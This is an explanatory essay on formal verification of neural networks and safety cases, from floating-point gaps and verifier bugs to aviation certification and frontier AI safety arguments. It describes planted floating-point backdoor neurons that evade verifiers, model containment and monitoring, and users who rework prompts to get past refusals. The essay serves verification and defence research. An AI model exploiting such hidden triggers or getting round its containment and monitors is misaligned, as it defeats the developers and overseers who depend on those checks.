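Every premise has to be well supported, so a flawless proof adds little if nobody has checked the range of the sensors. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the four premises and they are independent, confidence in the conclusion is 0.95^4, or 81%. Bloomfield and Rushby's more cautious rule adds the doubts together, which gives at least 80%. Reaching 95% overall requires about 98.7% confidence in each premise. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found that a safety case fragment with seven components needed 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95%, and they doubt that assessors could justify such figures for components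 that involve judgements about the future.

### The region and the property

When the verified region is a fixed box, the component can check for itself that its inputs lie inside. Before each run, the pump's software checks that both readings are between −1 and 1, and shuts the pump down if either is not. A sensor stuck at 0.3 would pass this check, but it could not push the command above 2.5, because the proof covers every pair of readings in the square, including false ones. A stuck sensor would matter for a property that relates the command to the true state of the plant.

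No such check works for robustness proofs around test images. A new photograph usually lies outside all the verified regions, so the system would have to compute a new certificate for it.

The property can fail to capture the harm even when the region is right. If the real pressure briefly overshoots the command by 0.3 bar, the hose is safe only if y is at most 2.2. The toy network meets this limit, and branch and bound proves it with a bound of 2, but the bound of 2.41 from quadratic constraints is no longer tight enough. If the hose carries coolant, too little pressure may be as dangerous as too much. The network commands zero pressure on a quarter of the square, which an upper limit on y does not rule out.

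One line of ordinary code can enforce a fixed upper limit more simply, by cutting y off at 2.5. Verification is more useful when the safe output depends on the input. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) gives the example of a car following another. If the following car is closing at speed v and can brake at rate B, it needs a distance of v²/(2B) to avoid a collision, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s and 5 m/s². The property to verify is that the network brakes at rate B or harder whenever the gap exceeds that distance. The equations of motion then imply that the cars never touch.

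Komendantskaya divides such a proof into three lemmas: the network has a certain property; any network with that property behaves correctly once the surrounding code has converted its inputs and outputs; and any program that contains such a component is safe. Verifiers prove only the first. The conversion in the second is easy to overlook. Developers usually scale inputs to a range such as [-1, 1], and if the car's software divides speeds by 40 while the proof assumes 50, the theorem about braking applies to the wrong speeds.

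For many tasks nobody can write down the property, since there is no formula for "pedestrian". A safety case can use robustness as one supporting claim, but it needs other evidence that the answers are right to begin with.

### Exact arithmetic and the deployed program

Most verifiers analyse the network as an exact function of real numbers. The deployed program uses floating-point numbers, which hold a limited number of digits, and it rounds after each operation. As a result, the order of addition can change the answer. In the double-precision format, 2^53 + 1 rounds back to 2^53. Consider the sum

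1 + 1 + 2^53 − 2^53

In double-precision arithmetic, a computer that adds 1 + 1 + 2^53 − 2^53 from left to right gets 2. One that starts with 2^53 and adds the 1s separately loses each to rounding, so it gets 0 after subtracting 2^53. The order depends on the hardware, the software library and even the number of inputs the program processes together.

Outward rounding, which protects interval arithmetic from its own rounding errors, does not solve this problem. Adding from left to right requires no rounding in this example, so interval arithmetic returns [2, 2]. That interval contains the exact sum but not the 0 that another machine would compute. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed one. They prove that interval bounds cover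 the deployed result if the verifier uses the deployed network's order of operations, precision and rounding, but can miss it otherwise. A tighter shape of set doesn't help, because CROWN's linear bounds reduce to interval arithmetic for a sum of constants like this one, and zonotopes have the same weakness.

To show the consequences, Szász and colleagues built neurons like this sum into an MNIST classifier, so that a change in precision or order would make it misclassify images. The classifier normally got 98.11% of the test images right, but only 0.11% when the hidden behaviour was active. One version, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, failed on single images but worked on batches of ten.

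They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. Every configuration missed both the behaviour that a different precision triggers and the hardest order-based version, which adds 512 ones before the large number and its negative. None of the eight software and hardware environments they tried triggered that order-based version, although other orders would.

Someone would probably have to plant such neurons, since ordinary training is unlikely to produce weights of 2^53. In the toy network, single-precision rounding changes y by less than a millionth, and the claim that y is at most 2.5 has a margin of 0.5. The risk is probably small when the network comes from a trusted team and the margin is clear, but it is serious when the supplier is untrusted or the margin is tiny. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already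 constructed images that exploit rounding error to fool networks that complete verifiers had verified.

A standard error bound from numerical analysis holds for every order of summation. For n terms in double precision, the error is at most about (n − 1)·2^−53 times the sum of the terms' absolute values. For the sum above, this bound is 6, so the interval becomes [-4, 8], which includes 0. Widening intervals this way loosens the bounds throughout the network and still requires knowing the precision.

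Later changes to the system raise a similar doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby give no weight to evidence from a previous version unless someone can show that it still applies, and a retrained network is a new version. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, warn that when verification is done outside the safety-case workflow, a change to the system may not trigger a new proof. Their tools rerun the proofs and update the evidence automatically, but they work on models of robot control software, not neural networks. Szász and colleagues' results suggest that for a neural network, even a new batch size should count as a change.

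### Wrong verdicts

A verifier can also be wrong about the exact network. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a certifier by Leino and others that divides the margin between class scores by a Lipschitz constant. In an ordinary MNIST network, they repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which leaves the function unchanged because 2·ReLU(z/2) equals ReLU(z). But once the weights became small, a bug made the certifier compute a Lipschitz constant that was far too small. It reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and robust at an l2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

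A second bug certified any output whose class scores were all equal, at any radius. A tie is the least robust output possible, and an attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces one.

Solver tolerances cause another kind of error. Linear and integer optimisation solvers treat a constraint as satisfied if the violation is very small, so they can accept a "counterexample" that does not quite break the claim. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) tested verifiers on networks mathematically proven to be robust, and several tools classified them as not robust, mostly because of numerical tolerances. A separate test on provably non-robust networks found a more dangerous bug in a popular verifier, which mishandled claims that can fail in several ways, such as "class 2 wins or class 3 wins", and classified some of these networks as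 robust. The current version no longer has this bug.

*SoundnessBench* (2024), a test set with deliberately hidden counterexamples, revealed bugs in the established tools α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. Most benchmarks are worse at exposing such bugs. The image-transformer benchmark in VNN-COMP, on which ACT's 200 "holds" answers went uncontradicted, leaves out nearly all images on which an attack could fool the network. Its designers warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

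In the main track of the 2026 competition, the organisers penalised 1,135 answers.

| Tool | Penalised answers | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, three others 4 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | logical formulas |
| ACT | 10 | distribution shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generation |
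| CORA | 1 | logical formulas |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These counts include "violated" answers without a valid counterexample, so they overstate the number of false proofs. But they may also miss false proofs that no tool contradicted. The α,β-CROWN team received its only penalty on the benchmark it had designed.

The new rule for counterexamples covers outputs as well as inputs. The organisers compute each output with a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software. If the output misses the violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer cannot overturn another tool's "holds". For example, it is true that the toy network's y is at most 2.00005, and a tool that proves this gets full points. A tool that submits x1 = 1, x2 = 0 as a counterexample also gets full points, because the output of 2 misses the violation by only 0.00005. Ladner and colleagues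 call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how the software runs the network.

Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, received no penalties, although the AI coding agent Claude Code wrote most of it. This record is good evidence that the tool usually works, as it would be for a tool written by people. But it doesn't prove the code correct in either case, so a safety case needs some way to check individual answers.

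### Checking the verifier or its proof

One approach is to prove the verifier's code correct. Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a language whose tools check mathematically that a program meets its specification. The certifier calculates with exact fractions and replaces power iteration, a common method for estimating a layer's sensitivity, because that method does not guarantee an upper bound. The proof assumes that the class scores the certifier receives are the network's exact outputs, so rounding inside the network could still undermine the safety claim.

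Large verifiers are harder to treat this way. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, used Dafny to prove that the central part of the VERAPAK verifier, which divides up the input region, works correctly and always finishes. Users can swap the routines that analyse each piece, and the proof does not cover those routines.

The alternative is to leave the verifier unproved and have it output a proof that a much simpler program can check. The proof contains the tree of cases and, for each case, a list of multipliers. In the toy network's case with both neurons active, y equals 2·x1. Multiplying x1 ≤ 1 by 2 gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts the assumption that y exceeds 2.5. The checker only has to do this arithmetic for each case and confirm that the cases cover every possibility. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers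 exist whenever linear conditions are contradictory.

Komendantskaya describes how this worked for the verifier Marabou. Isac and others made Marabou produce such proofs, but their checker was a C++ program with its own rounding errors. Desmartin and others then wrote a checker that uses exact arithmetic in the theorem prover Imandra, and proved the checker correct.

Proofs can be very large, partly because verifiers store many intermediate results that turn out to be unnecessary. The best method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes 37–82% of a proof on average and cuts checking time by 30–88%. To handle large networks, verifiers increasingly replace them with simpler abstract ones, but proof-producing tools had not supported this step when Elboher, Isac and colleagues wrote *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025).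 They propose proving the claim for the abstract network and, separately, proving that the abstraction is sound.

Each remedy deals with different defeaters:

| Remedy | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outward rounding | Rounding errors in the verifier's bounds | Bugs; a different order or precision in use |
| Fixed order and precision, which the verifier also follows | Differences between the exact and deployed network | Bugs in the verifier |
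| Proof with a verified checker | Bugs in the verifier's search | Rounding in the deployed network; a wrongly stated claim |
| Formally verified certifier | Bugs and rounding in the certifier | Rounding in the deployed network |

Engineers can also avoid floating-point numbers by storing and running the network with integers or fixed-point numbers, whose rounding errors are easier to bound. The verifier must then analyse that version of the network.

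### Matching the guarantee to the claim

A guarantee "for every input in X" is the strongest, and it holds even if an attacker chooses the input from X. A guarantee "for this test input" usually covers every input in a small region around it, but not other test inputs. A guarantee "with 95% coverage" allows one random input in 20 to fall outside the set. "No violation found" means only that a search did not find a counterexample.

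Bloomfield and Rushby's account of evidence helps to judge a search. Good evidence e must be more likely if the claim c is true than if it is false. One measure of its weight is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

which is 1 for decisive evidence and 0 for worthless evidence. Suppose 100 random inputs to the toy network show no violation. If a false claim would fail on 2.6% of inputs, as "at most 1.9" does, the chance of seeing no violation is about 7%, and the weight is about 0.86. If it would fail on one input in a million, the weight is 0.00005. The same clean test is therefore strong evidence against common failures and almost none against rare ones. Its wording matters too. "Passed 100 tests" could describe a system that failed 50 others, so Bloomfield and Rushby would have the claim state that the successes were consecutive and that no other failures occurred.

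Some safety claims do not need a guarantee for every input. If the plant can tolerate one excessive command in 1,000, and its inputs are random, a sampled bound may be enough. A proof can also be combined with a probabilistic bound. If a proof covers the square and readings fall outside it in at most one operation in 10,000, the command exceeds 2.5 at most that often.

Neither percentage in a PAC guarantee measures how confident an assessor is that the guarantee's assumptions are right. Barrett and colleagues compare that confidence to a weather forecaster's track record, which is separate from any percentage in the forecast.

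### One verdict, several grounds

A competition tool's "holds" can rest on very different kinds of evidence. The scoring rules have no separate category for a probabilistic answer, so NNV could return "holds" after either a star-set proof or a conformal calculation. SobolBox bases its "holds" answers on sampling and optimisation, and they earned full points 204 times in the 2026 main track.

Many of those answers were right. On ACAS Xu, SobolBox got credit for 115 "holds" answers, while the best verifiers proved 139. On the image-generation benchmark, it got credit for nine, one more than any other tool, but also received two penalties. Its score does not show which of its answers a proof could support. Anyone who cites a verdict in a safety case should therefore name the tool, its version and the mode that produced the answer.

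### Certified accuracy as a statistic

The CNN-7 network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, which means that for 6,604 of the 10,000 test images, the network's answer was correct and the verifier proved it robust. If the verifier is sound, each of these certificates is a proof, but the percentage is an estimate of how often the same procedure would succeed on new images from the same source. Counting only sampling error, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 65.1% to 67.0%. With 100 test images, the margin would be about nine percentage points either way.

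The percentage does not certify the network's answer on a new image. That requires running the verifier on the image, which took up to 1,000 seconds in this experiment. Even then, the certificate shows only that the answer stays the same for nearby inputs. People had labeled the test images, so those answers could be checked for correctness, but new images in use have no such labels.

### Wording the claims

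For the toy network, each kind of evidence supports a differently worded claim. The sampled claims assume independent inputs drawn uniformly from the square.

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Sound proof over the square | For every x1 and x2 in [-1, 1], the exact network's output is at most 2.5. |
| Certificate around the input (0.5, 0.2) | If neither coordinate moves by more than 0.1, the exact output is at most 1.2. |
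| Conformal bound, 999 samples | A new output is at most the calibrated bound (here about 1.81) with at least 95% probability, averaged over possible calibration samples. |
| PAC bound, 999 samples | With 95% confidence in the sampling, at least 95% of inputs give an output of at most 1.85. |
| 999 tests of a fixed limit, no failures | With 95% confidence, at most 0.30% of inputs give an output above 2.5. |
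| Search without a violation | The stated search found no output above 2.5. |
| Counterexample | At x1 = 1, x2 = 0 the output is 2, so the limit of 1.9 does not hold. |

To turn the first claim into one about the pump, the engineers must add the network's version, the arithmetic it uses and the reason 2.5 bar is safe.

### What "unknown" permits

"Unknown" means that this tool, with these settings and this time limit, did not settle the question. Complete verifiers can return "unknown" too. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) notes that under a time limit, complete verifiers resolve only some questions, as incomplete ones do, though a longer limit lets them resolve more.

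An inconclusive run may still prove a weaker property. The triangle relaxation cannot show that the toy network's output is at most 2.5, but it does show that the output is at most 3, which would be enough for a stronger hose. If a verifier divides the region into 1,000 cells and proves the property for 990, the engineers may claim it for those 990. They can have the software shut the pump down in the other ten, or keep splitting them. They must not leave the ten out of the count and report that every completed check succeeded.

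## Aviation assurance and frontier AI safety cases

Set-based proof is most useful when engineers can describe every possible input and write down what the network must do with it. Some aircraft systems nearly meet these two conditions. Nobody can yet do either for the large models that people use as assistants and agents, and their developers rely on other kinds of evidence.

### ACAS Xu as a certification case

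ACAS X is a family of systems that detect possible collisions between aircraft and advise how to avoid them. ACAS Xa gives pilots vertical advice, and ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, also advises turns. Their designers modelled encounters between two aircraft, scored every possible piece of advice in every situation, and stored the scores in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and picks the advice with the best score.

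The ACAS Xu score table is too large for an aircraft's flight management computer. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put the raw scores at hundreds of gigabytes. Even a horizontal table thinned out by a factor of about 180 exceeds 2 GB, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained small networks to imitate the table. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft.

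Aviation standards give ranges for these quantities, so a single box can contain every situation the system has to handle. Few other uses of neural networks support the first premise of the safety argument so easily. Engineers can also write down properties the network must satisfy, such as never reporting "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

Christensen and colleagues credit Reluplex, an early verifier, with proving ten such properties on early ACAS Xu networks. On the competition benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved the property in 139 of the 186 questions and found a counterexample in the other 47. Both kinds of result are useful to a certification authority, but the properties restrict the advice only in the situations they describe, so they do not establish that a network agrees with the table everywhere else.

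### What EASA asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft in Europe. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning lists objectives for anyone applying for approval, along with the means EASA anticipates they will use to meet them. Several of these objectives concern verification. The "operating domain" in the table is the set of conditions in which the component has to work.

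| Objective | What the applicant should do | Anticipated means |
|---|---|---|
| LM-10 | Verify the trained model's behaviour against its requirements | Tests based on the requirements, with an analysis confirming that they cover every requirement |
| LM-12 | Verify stability under input fluctuations, such as sensor noise, over the whole operating domain | Normal cases, singular points, edge and corner cases |
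| LM-13 | Verify robustness in adverse conditions | Edge cases such as snow or fog, inputs from outside the domain, adversarial inputs |
| IMP-06 | Verify that converting the model for its final platform has not harmed its properties | Specific methods, for example formal ones |
| IMP-07 | Assess differences between the platforms used for training and for verification | Analysis of mathematical libraries and similar causes |
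| EXP-05 | Enable the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the domain | – |

EASA calls formal methods promising for robustness but, in the current state of research, apparently "limited to local evaluations". It suggests using them to search for adversarial inputs, which developers can then add to the training data. This role is modest because such a search yields counterexamples but no proof. The word "local" fits image classifiers, where each proof covers the inputs near one image, but it fits ACAS Xu less well because some of its properties cover wide ranges of flight situations.

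EASA is more demanding about conversion, and expects applicants to need methods such as formal verification to show that a model keeps its properties when engineers change its format or arithmetic. Debbas and colleagues' zonotope analysis of low-precision networks addresses this kind of problem. IMP-07 covers part of the gap between exact and deployed networks that Szász and colleagues exploited, but it does not apply if the applicant verifies all the model's properties on the target platform.

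None of these objectives prescribes a shape for the verifier's sets or requires the applicant to report how loose the bounds are. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a study of formal methods for such objectives, concludes that these methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour. It deliberately recommends no particular method or tool.

The omission matters little where a proof succeeds. But LM-12 covers the whole operating domain, so an applicant who relies on set-based proof has to account for every "unknown" result, either by splitting further or by providing other evidence.

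### Standards still in preparation

EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03, open for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation that may operate with no human present. According to Christensen and colleagues, LM-10 carries over almost word for word under a new number, and LM-13 also has a direct successor. Separately, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act.

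Industry is writing its own standard through two bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presents the seventh draft. The first issue would cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. It would also exclude software at the two most critical levels, A and B. Aviation's scale runs from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety.

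This limit probably excludes ACAS X, the field's favourite example. Christensen and colleagues warn that wrong advice from ACAS X could have catastrophic consequences, and developers cannot use the standard for this function if the safety assessment puts it above level C. The committee had about 1,800 comments to deal with after the first ballot and was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

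A 2023 standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, already covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving that neural networks are robust, but it is not specific to aviation.

### Safety Nets

For LM-10, the obvious requirement for a network that imitates a table is to give the table's advice in every situation. A *Safety Net* meets this requirement by using a list of exceptions. Engineers compare the network with the table in advance and list every situation in which the two disagree. In flight, the software checks the list first and runs the network only if the situation is not on it.

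The original version, by Damour and others in 2021, used enclosures. They divided a reduced set of flight situations into 304,000 boxes and checked each box for any network advice inconsistent with the table. They settled many boxes quickly with DeepPoly's linear bounds and ran slower exact solvers on the rest. Any box that remained unconfirmed went on the list. A loose enclosure adds boxes where the network was right to the list, which wastes memory but does not affect safety.

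Christensen and colleagues run the network at every point of a grid instead of using the enclosures. They use HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source stand-ins for the horizontal and vertical systems.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions on the list | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
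| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the list | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |

An answer takes less than 60 microseconds on a workstation, and the aircraft needs only one per second. A badly trained network needs a longer list than a good one, but it is no less safe at the grid points because the list catches all its errors.

The memory saving is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare the Safety Nets' combined sizes, 4.76 MiB for HCAS and 222.83 MiB for VCAS, with at least 4 GiB for a table-based ACAS X. But HCAS and VCAS are stand-ins with far smaller grids than the real system. A plain array that stores one byte of advice per grid point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets. A more compact list could shrink the VCAS Safety Net to an estimated 20 MiB, smaller than the one-byte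 array but not by much.

The method might be worthwhile at full scale, where Christensen and colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion grid points for each part of ACAS Xu. Checking them at 20 microseconds each would take under seven hours. The length of the list at that scale is unknown, and they caution that their sizes do not predict those of a certified system.

More fundamentally, the guarantee holds only at the grid points. In flight, the software rounds each situation to the nearest grid point, whereas the original tables interpolate between points. Bearings on the HCAS grid are 9 degrees apart, so for an aircraft 20,000 feet away, rounding can shift the position the software uses almost 1,600 feet to the side. The advice is then correct for an encounter slightly different from the real one. Sensor noise can also push a reading across the midpoint between two grid points and change the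 advice. The check is therefore strong evidence for LM-10 on the grid, but weaker evidence for stability and robustness, which Christensen and colleagues also list among the objectives it addresses.

Checking points can support a claim about a continuous region if something limits how fast the output changes. A grid on the toy network's square with points 0.5 apart has 25 points, and the largest output at any of them is 2. Every input lies within 0.25 of a grid point in each coordinate, and the network's Lipschitz constant in the l∞ norm is 2, so y can exceed 2 by at most 0.5. Twenty-five ordinary runs are therefore enough to prove that y is at most 2.5 across the square. In effect, each point stands for a small cube around it. When the output is advice instead of a number, the same argument needs a margin between the best and second-best scores, and that margin shrinks to zero at the boundary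 between two pieces of advice.

### What frontier safety cases rest on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, most of which are large language models. Their developers have also begun to write safety cases, but they have no fixed reference like the ACAS Xu table to start from. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that classical safety cases assume a precise specification and known ways of failing. Developers train a language model on a low-level objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and discover afterwards what it can do. An organisation that builds on another developer's model may not control when that model changes.

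Lee and colleagues include formal methods among seven families of evidence. The others range from experiments and field data to expert judgement and comparison with an existing system. Developers often use comparison in place of a specification. If nobody can define an acceptable error rate for a task, for example, a developer may argue that the model does no worse than the people or software it replaces.

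Barrett and colleagues distinguish three main arguments that a model will not cause a particular harm: it lacks the skill (*inability*), it has the skill but safeguards prevent its use (*control*), or it has the skill but will not misuse it (*trustworthiness*). Their example is an inability argument about cyberattacks, based on the claims that the model would not help attackers with conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Tests can support both claims, but a model may have a skill that the tests fail to bring out.

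Barrett and colleagues also tried to assign probabilities to the doubts about such a case, using several language models in place of a panel of experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce but does not make them accurate.

An inability argument can also become outdated. Lee and colleagues note that a model's behaviour can change qualitatively with its scale, prompts or further training, so tests of one version may not apply to the next. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, a reassuring test result is weak evidence if a model with the skill would probably have produced it too.

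A control argument needs evidence about the safeguards. A developer might claim, for example, that a model has no route to the internet and that an order to halt stops it within a minute. Both claims are precise enough to prove or test directly, but they concern the software around the model, so confirming them would not show what the model does if the containment fails.

Developers can also monitor a model while people use it. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, points out that monitoring lacks ground truth at run time. The pump's software only has to compare two readings with fixed limits, but a monitor for a language model has to classify answers as harmful or harmless, and it can be wrong.

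The aircraft software standard DO-178C sets how much assurance work each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers must decide for themselves how much is enough. One option is for a developer to claim that the probability of damage above a stated amount is below a stated limit, rather than that a model poses no cyber risk. Confidence in this weaker claim may be higher, but the developer still needs evidence for the limit.

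### Why set-based proof does not reach language models

Size is the most obvious obstacle. In the 2026 competition, the strongest verifier settled fewer than two thirds of the questions about image transformers with about 70,000 parameters. Language models use the same basic architecture, and the largest have more than a million times as many parameters. A language model also runs in a loop, producing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and taking each one back as input. A 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 passes, twice as many as the pole-balancing task that no control-loop verifier solved.

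The set of possible text prompts is finite, like the HCAS grid, but too large to check point by point. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ ways to replace three tokens of a 100-token prompt. At a million prompts a second, running them all would take about 640,000 years. A verifier could instead enclose the tokens' numerical representations in boxes, but, as with the sentence classifiers, a reported violation might not correspond to any real text.

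Even a perfect verifier needs a property to prove. *Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because they typically have no analytical form. The participants also found no single concise definition of safety. The same explanation of a software flaw may help one reader repair it and another exploit it, so whether the explanation is harmful depends partly on how the reader uses it.

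Developers could use a second network to score texts for harmfulness and try to prove that the score stays low. Any mistakes in the scoring network would then carry over to what the proof shows about harm. Some properties can be stated exactly, such as that a model never prints a particular password, but a few lines of ordinary code can enforce that property without any proof about the model.

### Statistical certificates and adaptive users

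Sampling avoids the problem of scale because it can produce a valid certificate for a model of any size. Suppose an evaluator writes a program that generates harmful requests at random, varying the topic, the wording and the tricks used to get round a refusal. The evaluator draws 1,000 requests, and a reviewer finds no harmful answers. If the reviewer's labels are right, then by the same calculation as for the toy network, the model gives harmful answers to at most 0.30% of the requests the program generates, with 95% confidence.

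The certificate offers little protection against a persistent user. If the true rate is 0.3%, somebody who draws 1,000 requests from the same program has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A user who studies each refusal and changes the next request does better still. Those requests no longer come from the evaluator's distribution, so they are not exchangeable with the sample. The user may find a wording that gets a harmful answer every time, and the certificate would still be true.

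The sampling assumption does hold if the defender draws the random numbers, as in randomized smoothing. For example, a filter can judge whether a 100-token prompt is harmful by keeping ten tokens at random, classifying only those, and repeating this many times before taking a majority vote. If an attacker replaces five tokens, about 58% of the random selections contain none of them, so at most 42% can be classified differently. If 95% of the selections from the original prompt were classified as harmful, at least 53% still are, and the filter's verdict doesn't change. With six replacements, the guaranteed share falls to 47%, which is too low to certify the verdict.

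This guarantee holds whichever five tokens the attacker chooses, and however much the attacker knows about the filter, because the deletions are drawn afresh each time. It covers more than 10³¹ altered prompts. But the filter must be able to recognise a harmful request from a tenth of its words, which is a demanding requirement. The guarantee also covers only replacements, and a completely rewritten request is outside the certified region.
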